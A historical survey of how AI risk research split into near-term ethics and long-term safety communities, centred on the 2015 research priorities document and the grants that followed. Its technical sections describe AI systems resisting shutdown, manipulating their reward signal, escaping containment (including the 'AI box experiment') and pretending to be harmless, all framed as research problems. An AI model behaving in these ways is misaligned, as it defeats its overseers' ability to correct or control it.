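# The Short-Term and Long-Term Framing of AI Risk Research Since 2015

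## How AI concerns were sorted before 2015

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often divide them into short-term and long-term risks. Short-term (or near-term) risks come from systems that exist or that people expect soon, and include lost jobs, weakened privacy, accidents with self-driving cars, and weapons that choose their own targets. Long-term risks would come from much more capable machines, and the chief worry is that people could lose control of them. In January 2015, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark circulated *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which listed topics worth studying under these two headings. In the years that followed, much the same division came to separate two groups of researchers, AI ethics and AI safety, whose relations have often been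 poor.

### The terms

People in AI ethics work mainly on problems with systems already in use, such as unfairness, poor accountability and loss of privacy, while people in AI safety work mainly on keeping increasingly capable systems reliable and under human control. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who places most of his own research on the safety side, called the difference largely a matter of emphasis. His examples of ethics concerns included biased systems, deepfakes, intellectual property and AI's energy use. He put existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at the centre of safety.

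Arguments about existential risk from AI usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. But a person can believe that superintelligence is possible and would be harmless, or doubt that anyone will ever build it and still fear a catastrophe from less capable AI.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, found that writers use "long-term" both for problems that will only arise far in the future and for problems whose consequences will last a very long time. A problem can be long-term in one sense but not the other. For example, an algorithm in use today might entrench an inequality that persists for generations, which makes it a near-term problem by its cause and a long-term one by its effects. Häggström pointed out that after 2021 many forecasts of the time until transformative AI shrank from decades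 to single-digit years, and he proposed giving up the label "long-term" for that reason.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also noticed that people use the same pair of terms both to sort issues and to distinguish communities of researchers. Labour-market forecasting can be a short-term issue and superintelligence a long-term one even if the same people study both. To speak of near-term and long-term communities is to make a further claim about the researchers themselves, including what they read, whom they work with and which problems they think deserve funding. The fact that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put topics under two headings is therefore not by itself evidence that researchers belonged to two camps, or were about to. Judging what effect the headings had requires knowing how people sorted the same concerns beforehand.

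### Doubts inside the field, 1965–2009

Concern about controlling AI is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He said such a machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the pioneers of AI expected human-level machines soon but mostly gave no thought to what might come after them, or to whether their work carried any risk.

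Those early expectations failed, and the field went through "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, dates the split from then. His *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argued that most AI researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks and came to reject talk of human-level machines, while a minority kept pursuing them. Reputation was one factor. The AI veteran Nils Nilsson, whom both Baum and Bostrom quote, complained that colleagues were avoiding bold goals for fear of losing their respectability. Baum wrote after the quarrel had become public and based his portrait of the two sides on his reading and his own dealings with them, so his account may make the split look neater than it was. But his comparison with nanotechnology suggests that a field can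 divide this way without first being given a two-part list of concerns, since a mainstream majority there also pressed for attention and money to go to existing work at the expense of speculative, transformative work.

The best contemporary record of how AI researchers handled the matter comes from a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran in 2008–09. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the society's president, commissioned the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI's long-term future. The members conferred by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which the chairs chose partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.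 The chairs did not want the comparison taken too far, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on research in a fast-moving field, whereas many AI researchers found their own field's progress disappointingly slow.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the work of the panel's three subgroups. One, on "pace, concerns, control," considered the hopes and fears of lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers about where AI would lead. Another, on shorter-term challenges, wanted more research on AI methods that protect privacy, on passing control smoothly between machines and people, and on programs that can explain their reasoning. Its members also discussed malware that might study its victims at length before attacking, though they knew of no such case. The third subgroup dealt with ethical and legal questions, including who is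 liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen harm, and what follows when such systems advise on medical treatment or the targeting of weapons.

In 2009, ethics was therefore a separate category from both the near term and the far future. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later listed law and ethics under the short term.

Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (a popular name for the runaway change that such an explosion would bring) and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on those fears suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and bringing attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Similar arguments appeared in later disputes, but in 2009 this one came from leading AI researchers who thought that outsiders had the wrong idea of their field, and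 they were not dismissing safety research. The panelists felt that more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some of them wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could use technical work to determine how likely one was.

In his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled a general view that developments needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, sounded alarmist. Within five years, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. His account implies that opinion in the field was already changing before Russell and his co-authors wrote anything down.

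AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni among the panel's 25 participants. Both became prominent public critics of worry about superintelligence in 2015 and 2016. The list does not include what either of them argued at Asilomar, but their presence makes it unlikely that they first encountered the subject through the 2015 document.

This does not show that the later communities already existed. The sceptics of 2009 were mostly people who built AI systems, and they disagreed with futurists about what AI could become. Much of the ethics literature addressed a different question from the one that later defined the field. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who followed the panel's progress on their blog in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), had just published a book on artificial moral agents, that is, on how a machine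 might make moral decisions. The panel's interim report does not mention discrimination by algorithms, which soon became a central subject of AI ethics.

### Where people drew the line in 2014

Horvitz returned to the subject in 2014, when he persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI's influence on people and society, with a new report every five years. His framing paper, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), puts 18 topics in a single list. They include privacy, democracy, law, economics and warfare, as well as "loss of control of AI systems", which directly follows "safety and autonomy". Horvitz linked those last two topics, writing that better ways to specify and verify the behaviour of autonomous systems would bear on the fear of losing control of intelligent machines. He used the words "short-term" and "long-term" in passing but did not organise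 the topics by them. Five years earlier he had set up a panel with separate groups for near and far concerns, so the subject did not require either arrangement.

Although Horvitz's list was flat, it was not neutral. He expected delays in deploying useful AI, in hospitals for example, to keep doing more damage than the things people feared from it. He wanted research on loss of control partly because it might calm anxieties, even unwarranted ones, which he worried could slow or stop valuable work. Discrimination by algorithms is missing from his list too.

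Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year and made the opposite case, that the far prospect deserved serious work at once. Miles Brundage, in his review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), set out how the argument runs. Bostrom treats the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, the developers supply most of the effort. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of it, and each improvement makes it better at improving itself, so growth may become very fast unless recalcitrance rises to match. Bostrom adds two theses about such a system's goals. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final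 goal, so an intelligent system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, would be useful to agents with very different final goals. Together, these make catastrophe a likely default outcome unless the designers take great care over the system's goals.

The critics whom Brundage cited questioned whether AI would improve as quickly as Bostrom forecast. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence means being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance much faster, which weakens the numerator of Bostrom's ratio. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought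 that growing complexity might limit machines as it limits human minds. None of the three, as Brundage reports them, complained that Bostrom was drawing attention from people whom AI was already harming. Brundage himself saw no conflict between the two concerns. He wrote that since AI already affected billions of people, governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever came.

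"Long-term" meant decades in this debate. Bostrom pooled several small surveys of experts, whose median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought later dates deserved more weight than those answers gave them. But he sorted AI risks by the kind of machine involved. He discussed the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading programs selling to one another briefly wiped a trillion dollars off American markets, but called it a digression because the programs were unsophisticated and the threat was "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence. He still drew lessons from the crash. Simple parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, a program will carry out a sensible instruction to disastrous effect once the assumption behind it fails, and some safeguards have to work automatically, as the one that halted trading did, because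 people are too slow.

In April 2014, as a film about a superintelligent machine opened in cinemas, Tegmark and Russell published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) in the Huffington Post with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. The Independent ran almost the same text on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Both versions contain the sentence that comes closest to the 2015 headings: AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

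This formula combines a division by date with a division by type of problem. The question of who controls AI concerns power and law, while the question of whether anyone can control it is largely one for engineers. The dates and the types need not line up. For some minutes in 2010 nobody was in control of those trading programs, and if people do manage to control very capable machines, who controls them will matter a great deal. Hawking and his co-authors were also less strict about dates than the formula suggests. They put autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and superhuman machines "further ahead".

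The article mentioned the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons without setting this near concern against the far one or treating it as a lesser cause, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots keeps a summary of the article on its website. The article also complained that little serious research was going on outside a few non-profit institutes, naming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This complaint fits the far concern much better than the near ones, since the AAAI panel had already found valuable work on privacy in 2009. It also points to a small circle of people organised around long-term risk. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted in announcing the article there.

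By January 2015, Russell and Tegmark had moved on to the research priorities document, which reused some of the article. A sentence on the benefits of AI reappears almost whole, without the hope of ending war. Horvitz, Selman and two other members of the AAAI panel commented on the draft. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called their document a natural continuation of efforts like that panel, but they listed the panel under short-term research on professional ethics, even though its title included "long-term". They were drawing on a decades-old disagreement about the far future, and nobody had yet connected it to a division between ethics and safety. Their way of ordering a research list may have helped produce two communities, or it may have recorded a split that already existed.

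## January 2015: what the research priorities document says

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's list grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, organised the meeting with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post by CRASSH, another Cambridge research centre. About 80 AI researchers, industry leaders, economists, lawyers and ethicists attended, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*. The organisers excluded journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, so participants could not share anyone's remarks without the speaker's permission.

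The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the event's programme. After a morning of overview talks, near-term and long-term subjects had equal time, with a three-hour session on each of four themes: the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion is "science or fiction", and law and ethics.

The document draws heavily on the work of people who spoke at the conference. Its economics items cite all three speakers from the economics session (Andrew McAfee, James Manyika and Michael Osborne), and its legal items cite two of the three from the law session, David Vladeck on liability for vehicles and Heather Roff on weapons. It also repeats a joke from the programme, which said that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 yearly deaths on American roads, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits and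 no thank-you notes. The document changes the figures to 40,000 deaths and 20,000 lawsuits.

### The open letter

A short open letter, also titled *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, went out with the longer document attached. It called for more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial" and cited the attached document for examples. The letter has no short-term or long-term lists and does not mention superintelligence. It uses "long-term" only in the name of the 2008–09 AAAI panel.

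More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER in Cambridge. By the time AI Magazine, the AAAI's journal, reprinted the letter that winter, it had nearly 7,000 signatories. They included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superintelligence, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who led large research programmes in mainstream AI. Bloomberg Business reported that Tegmark was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Etzioni, who thought talk of danger maligned their field.

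The letter's signatories only had to agree that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely, and that there was useful work to start on. Etzioni's signature is good evidence that he accepted that much, but signing is no evidence that he or anyone else on the list approved of the two headings or of everything under them.

The press mostly read the document as a warning about killer machines. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for alarming headlines and, unlike them, interviewed people involved. Selman, who had contributed to the document, said it was meant to calm the hysteria and raise near-term concerns. He described superintelligence as "not that big of a worry for us" and thought a few people should work on defining it more clearly. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future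 of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost exclusively on superintelligence. The reporter soon updated the article because Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for research grants, to be administered by the institute, and admitted to having underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. Selman and Musk both supported the document but wanted quite different things from it.

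### The short-term list

The fullest early text of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* is dated 23 January 2015. Its short-term part has three groups of topics: economics, law and ethics, and computer science.

The economic group has four items. The first is forecasting which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and with what effect on wages. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that AI might make humanity much richer overall and still concentrate income in fewer hands. The second item is research on other markets, such as finance and insurance, that AI could disrupt by learning to predict people's behaviour. The third is policy, including education, apprenticeships, public works, minimum wages, taxes, the safety net and a basic income. It also includes studying what allows people to flourish without having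 to work, with the aristocrats of antiquity and many present-day citizens of Qatar as cases. The fourth is economic measurement, because GDP per person may be a poor guide to the good and harm that heavy automation does.

Law and ethics has five:

- **Liability for autonomous vehicles.** What legal framework would best secure the safety benefits of self-driving cars and drones? Should existing internet law cover AI, or does AI need law of its own? The authors mentioned a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo for a Federal Robotics Commission.
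- **Machine ethics.** How should a vehicle weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near-certainty of costly damage to property, and should there be national standards for such choices?
- **Autonomous weapons.** Can they comply with humanitarian law? If states should ban them, can anyone define autonomy precisely enough, and enforce the ban? If they are legal, where do they fit in a chain of command, and what counts as "meaningful human control"? Might they make wars easier to start, even by accident?
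- **Privacy.** How does the right to privacy apply when AI can interpret the data from cameras, phone lines and emails?
- **Professional ethics.** What part should computer scientists play in the law and ethics of AI?

The document then lists two broader policy questions: which policies are worth studying, and how to judge them. The suggested criteria include whether anyone can check compliance with a policy, whether it reduces risk, and whether it avoids stifling useful technology.

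The short-term section of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" consists almost entirely of questions and seldom takes a side. For example, it asks whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work but does not call for one. Some of the topics are hard to think of as short-term. A society in which many people live well without working would need far more automation than existed in 2015.

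### Four technical headings, used twice

The computer science group is about robustness, meaning that a system reliably behaves as its makers intend. For this group, the document cites a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible way to make them safe. Etzioni, whom Tegmark hoped to win over in 2015, had thus made a version of the document's central point two decades earlier.

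"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" groups robustness research under verification, validity, security and control, and uses the same four headings in its long-term part. That part concerns systems that would learn from experience with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

| Heading | The question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
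|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its formal requirements | Proving things about a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | An agent that takes control of its own reward signal |
| Security | Can I stop others from manipulating it? | Keeping attackers out of a system | Keeping a potentially harmful system inside a "container" |
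| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Passing control of a vehicle from the computer to a person | Designing a system that does not resist being switched off |

**Verification** means proving that a system meets a formal specification. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gave the form of such a proof as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Engineers had already verified some conventional software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. AI is harder to verify because a robot acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows, and a system that learns will change after the designer has finished with it. Some learning methods have theoretical guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error will be no greater than ε. But most of these results assumed unrealistically simple conditions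 and still required enormous amounts of data.

The distinctive long-term problem is self-modification. Suppose a program takes an action only after proving, within some formal system S, that the action is safe. Before replacing itself with a better program that also relies on proofs in S, it would need to establish that whatever the new program proves safe really is safe. In effect, it would have to use S to show that S itself is reliable. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the obvious way of doing that, since a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. According to the document, it was not yet clear whether researchers could get round this, or whether other methods of comparable strength would have similar problems.

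**Validity** covers what can go wrong even when the proof is correct. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, or the requirement ψ may be a poor statement of what people wanted. The vacuum cleaner from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook has the second fault. Its owner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, so it meets the requirement by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The remedy is to reward a clean floor instead of the amount of dirt collected.

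The authors doubted that anyone could write down the right requirement for very capable systems that act across many domains. They gave the example of turning an entire body of law into a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome). Even a literal version was far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly because legislators expect people to apply laws flexibly. Rewarding good behaviour as it happens brings another problem, because a sophisticated agent may find that manipulating the reward signal is the surest way to a high reward. The vacuum cleaner also obtains its reward without doing what its owner wants, but it does so by moving dirt about rather than by interfering with the signal.

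As a remedy, the document suggests that researchers might build systems that acquire values as they run, instead of correcting one requirement. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's preferences from what they do. The document describes this as a promising line of research and does not present it as a solution.

Under **security**, the short-term concern is outside attackers, who will have more targets as AI systems take on critical roles and will use AI themselves. Research on verified software could remove flaws like Heartbleed, a bug that had exposed data on many websites the year before, and machine learning could help detect intrusions. The long-term part keeps all of this and adds a threat from the AI system itself. If researchers have not solved validity and control, they may need to confine a system to an environment it cannot escape, which may be easier if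 they design the system and its container together. The document says it is unclear whether progress in AI will make security easier or harder overall, but that defenders seem to have the advantage from a cryptographic point of view.

In the short term, **control** concerns cars and weapons. A person might have to approve a machine's actions, or might only supervise and step in when necessary. Either way, engineers have to design a working handover between the person and the machine. Automated driving was the obvious place to test this.

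The difficulty with very capable systems would be that they have a reason to prevent the handover, since a system will generally do worse at its task if someone switches it off. Here "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" turned Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into a research problem. It used the word "corrigible" for systems that do not resist such interference, and suggested looking for utility functions or decision procedures under which a system would not try to avoid shutdown. It also suggested limiting the scope of a system's goals and running experiments on simple systems that try to gather resources.

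### The insurance argument

Most of the people Tegmark wanted to reach doubted that machines would surpass humans any time soon. The research priorities document made a case for long-term research that did not depend on changing their minds. It argued that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance was negligible. To justify a modest investment, the probability "need not be high, merely non-negligible", just as a modest risk of fire justifies insuring a house.

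"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" supports the first step of its argument with two famous mistakes. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. The early history of AI has plenty of overoptimistic forecasts, but they don't weaken the argument much. Both kinds of mistake suggest that people should distrust confident forecasts about technology, including forecasts that something will never happen, and the first step requires only that.

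The step from a real possibility to a worthwhile investment is weaker. A rough formula, which is not in the document, makes it easier to see why:

expected benefit = p × h × r × L

Here p is the chance that someone builds such systems in the foreseeable future, h is the chance that they would then cause a disaster without the research, r is the share of that danger the research would remove, and L is the size of the loss. If p and h are each 10% and r is 1%, the research is worth up to a ten-thousandth of L, which is a lot of money if L is a catastrophe for humanity. But if research done in 2015 would make no difference to machines built decades later, r is zero and so is the benefit, however large the other numbers are. The insurance argument is about p. A householder can ignore r because an insurance policy pays out after a fire whether or not it did anything to prevent it. Safety research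 is more like fireproofing, which is worth buying only if it reduces the danger.

The comparison with home insurance is also limited because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, while nobody had comparable figures for AI. A householder also has to buy the policy before the fire, whereas researchers might learn more by waiting until they can see what advanced systems look like. The authors had a partial answer, because they expected much of the work on verification and machine learning to be useful in either case. Waiting would also be risky if capable systems arrived sooner than expected.

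The analogy supports a "modest" investment in long-term research, and even a firm sceptic might grant that some money should go to unlikely disasters. It does not show how much to spend, or that long-term research should come before anything on the short-term list. The research priorities document does not claim that it should, and describes long-term research as additional to the short-term work. An argument for spending something on a neglected possibility is much easier to accept than an argument about priorities, which may help to explain why so many people were able to sign.

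### What the two headings divide

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives no date at which the short term ends. It places topics in the long-term part based on the capability of the systems they concern, and leaves open when such systems would exist. If one had appeared in 2017, the problem of switching it off would still have belonged under "long-term". The label does not indicate when to do the research either, as the document calls for work on both lists to begin at once.

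The research priorities document stresses the continuity between short-term and long-term technical work. The long-term section on verification opens by "reprising the themes" of the short-term one. The long-term section on validity begins with the same definition as its short-term counterpart and adds that failures could do more harm once systems are more powerful. Each of the four headings has something new in its long-term version, but a computer scientist could move from self-driving cars to superintelligence while staying in the same research area.

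Economists and lawyers had no such path, because economics, law and policy appear only in the short-term part. The long-term part is almost entirely technical, apart from some forecasting. It has no items on who would own very capable machines, how people would share the wealth from them, or what governments should do if a company were about to build one. This division matches the contrast that Hawking and his co-authors drew in 2014 between who controls AI in the short term and whether anyone can control it in the long term.

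The authors did not explain this choice. They may have thought the social effects of such machines were too uncertain to study, or simply drawn on the literature that they and the conference speakers knew. The headings made it easy to think of the long-term problem as one for engineers and of social questions as belonging to the present, though the document's questions about life without work and about judging policies would apply at least as much to a world with very capable machines.

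Neither part has a separate item on discrimination by algorithms. The document mentions race, class and gender once, in the item on labour markets, where the authors warned that growing income inequality might fall along those lines. That concern is about who loses when machines do the work, which is different from the concern that a program for screening borrowers or job applicants might treat people worse because of their race. Selman described a related case to Popular Science, in which a mortgage company's learning system digs too far into an applicant's data, but he was worried about privacy.

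"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" says repeatedly that its examples are not exhaustive, so the absence of discrimination from its short-term priorities does not show that the subject was thought unimportant. Still, a researcher working on discrimination would not have found her field in a list that many of the best-known people in AI had endorsed. The omission may simply reflect the conference programme, which had no session on discrimination.

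### The printed version and the companion survey

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, published in AI Magazine that winter, kept the same two-part structure and items but changed several details. In January the authors had asked how to fit autonomous weapons into a chain of command so that responsibility would "be distributed". They now asked how responsibility could "remain associated with specific human actors", a more demanding standard. They also added questions about whether such weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, and how governments might enact the policies worth studying.

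They also cut some technical passages, including a short-term proposal for research on strong guarantees about the performance of machine learning. The long-term part still refers to that work as highlighted earlier. This is a small editing slip, but the lost passage was one of the places that clearly linked the short-term and long-term lists.

In the new conclusion, the authors wrote that people had called the agenda "anti-AI". "We vigorously contest this characterization," they replied, adding that AI researchers have a duty to make sure that the technology's effects are good. On 24 December, in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) answered a similar charge from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They wrote that managing the effects of powerful technology was "not Luddism, but common sense". In these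 exchanges, the two men were defending themselves against the charge that they worried too much about AI, not that they worried about the wrong things.

The Future of Life Institute also produced a much longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly to guide potential grant applicants. It repeats most of the shorter document and adds dozens of questions. The new short-term questions include why a few winners tend to dominate software industries, whether antitrust law can address this, and how many years' warning people will have before machines take over an industry. The long-term additions cover containment in detail. They include proposals to repeat the "AI box experiment", in which a person plays an AI and tries to talk a human guard into letting it out, and to study how to tell whether a system is only pretending to be harmless.

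The survey's treatment of the long term is less narrowly technical. Under long-term validity, a section on ethics covers whose values an AI should follow, given that people around the world disagree, and who should decide. A chapter on forecasting covers how governments and the public might react to advanced AI, and what would make a state ban or nationalise a project. Another chapter, "Policy and Collaboration", covers national and global rules for general AI and ways to monitor its development. It cites nuclear technology and biotechnology as encouraging examples because both had so far avoided global disasters. It also discusses which research communities would need to work together to build safe general AI, and what attitudes would help them.

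People at the institute had therefore thought about the politics of very capable machines, and had put much of that thinking in chapters outside both lists. The survey also includes long-term questions in its short-term section on verification, about which programming bugs would be most dangerous in a project to build a superintelligence. But the shorter document was the one attached to the open letter and published in AI Magazine, so readers were more likely to see its simpler division. The two documents hardly differ on discrimination. The survey repeats the sentence about race, class and gender and has no separate item on biased decisions.

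### Dietterich and Horvitz's agenda

Horvitz and the AAAI's new president, Tom Dietterich, who had both commented on the draft, published their own agenda in 2015. An early version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 26 January, three days after the date on the research priorities text. The full article, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, appeared in the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

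Dietterich and Horvitz named five kinds of near-term risk, four of which correspond closely to the four technical headings. Bugs in AI software are a problem of verification, and cyberattacks are a problem of security. "Shared autonomy" is a problem of control, and their example was an airline pilot who takes over from an autopilot without clearly understanding what the aircraft is doing. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" is a failure of validity, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible and it sets off at 125 miles an hour with no regard for pedestrians. They thought many of the frightening stories about superintelligence were versions of this problem, so they too saw the near and far technical problems as related. The fifth risk was the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

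Unlike Russell and his co-authors, they ranked near-term risks above long-term ones. They wrote that computer scientists should keep studying the loss of control over machines, even if the risk was very small and far off, but "more importantly" should concentrate on the near-term risks. They thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what was known about the limits of computation. They added that a system could be dangerous without being especially intelligent if people gave it control of weapons or financial markets without proper oversight. This danger is hard to classify in a scheme that sorts risks by how capable the machine is.

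They placed economics differently as well. It is on their near-term list, but towards the end of the article they also listed the disruption of the economy by automation among the "longer-term concerns", next to superintelligence, and called for work on it with economists and political scientists. So in the same year, two people who knew the research priorities document well classed a social question as both near-term and longer-term. Their article does not mention discrimination by algorithms either.

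## 2015–2018: how two lists became two camps

The research priorities document soon became the basis of a grant programme, according to the Future of Life Institute's annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015). The institute published the document when it invited researchers to apply for the first $6 million of Elon Musk's donation. If the two headings were dividing researchers, the grants are one of the first places the division should show.

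### The 2015 grants

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The individual grants add up to $6.7 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, contributed $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

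The Future of Life Institute did not label the projects short-term or long-term, but its *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes each one, so they can be sorted by the document's headings. A project counts as long-term here if its summary is mainly about machines with human-level or greater general ability, or if it addresses a problem that the document raises only in its long-term part, such as self-modification or learning human values from observation. Every other project goes under the short-term heading that fits it best.

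| Heading | Grants | Amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term: economics | 3 | $345,318 | Financial markets run by trading programs; a summit on the future of work |
| Short-term: law and ethics | 4 | $558,892 | Liability for autonomous systems; human control of weapons |
| Short-term: computer science | 14 | $2,535,144 | Systems that notice when they face something new; proofs about the software in cars and aircraft |
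| Long-term | 15 | $3,177,426 | Agents that do not resist correction; forecasting human-level AI |
| Neither | 1 | $88,050 | A summer school for gifted teenagers |

By this count 21 grants, with 51% of the money, were short-term, and 15 grants, with 47%, were long-term.

Six grants could be classified differently, three of them now counted as long-term and three as short-term. Among the long-term grants, Paul Christiano proposed systems that act as a human overseer would have acted, which might equally be a study of present-day control. Kaj Sotala planned to teach moral concepts to existing deep-learning systems, and Adrian Weller's summary, on AI agents that police other agents, mentions superintelligent machines only in passing. Among the short-term grants, Vincent Conitzer hoped that his work on moral judgment would eventually guide highly advanced systems, David Parkes imagined a society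 containing a massive number of AIs, and Michael Webb studied tax policy on the way to a fully automated economy. Reclassifying the first three would leave 12 long-term grants, and reclassifying the other three instead would make 18. The long-term share of the money stays between 46% and 54%.

The programme funded both lists about equally, and the same panel chose all the winners. Owen Cotton-Barratt received a grant to model how safety research should be divided between near and distant horizons. He pointed out that work on near-term problems has to happen now or not at all, while distant problems can attract more people later. Heather Roff wrote in her grant summary that AI in weapons was a pressing issue now, not a problem for the distant future, though her funding came from money Musk had given largely out of fear of future risks.

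Despite the even split, the largest grant went to a long-term project, Nick Bostrom's proposal for a joint Oxford–Cambridge research centre. It received $1.5 million, more than four times as much as any other project and almost half of all the long-term money. Bostrom said the centre would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI" (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*). A centre can hire people and outlast a three-year project, so this grant probably did more than the others to build a separate long-term community. The centre's subject was policy, which the document's long-term list had left out.

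None of the grants funded research on discrimination by algorithms, and the reason is unclear. The document has no item on the subject, which may be why, but the funders kept the unsuccessful proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether researchers on discrimination applied and were rejected or never applied. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) mentions that some applicants were unsure which kinds of research were eligible.

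The institute called all 37 winners "AI safety research teams", including those working on liability, employment and codes of ethics, so its idea of AI safety in 2015 covered much of what people now call AI ethics. Open Philanthropy had a narrower idea. In a review about a year and a half into the projects, it worried that some researchers were presenting work they would have done anyway as safety research, instead of tackling open problems in "AI control or reliability". It also judged that it would probably not have funded the six policy and strategy projects directly, though it had little confidence in this because it had not looked at them closely. By then it had hired Dewey to run its grants on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy was starting to define safety by a set of technical problems, which would make it harder for a study of liability or jobs to qualify.

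### The quarrel in public

The institute announced the grants shortly before the film *Terminator Genisys* opened. Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Within a year, critics were saying that people like him were also distracting from the real issues.

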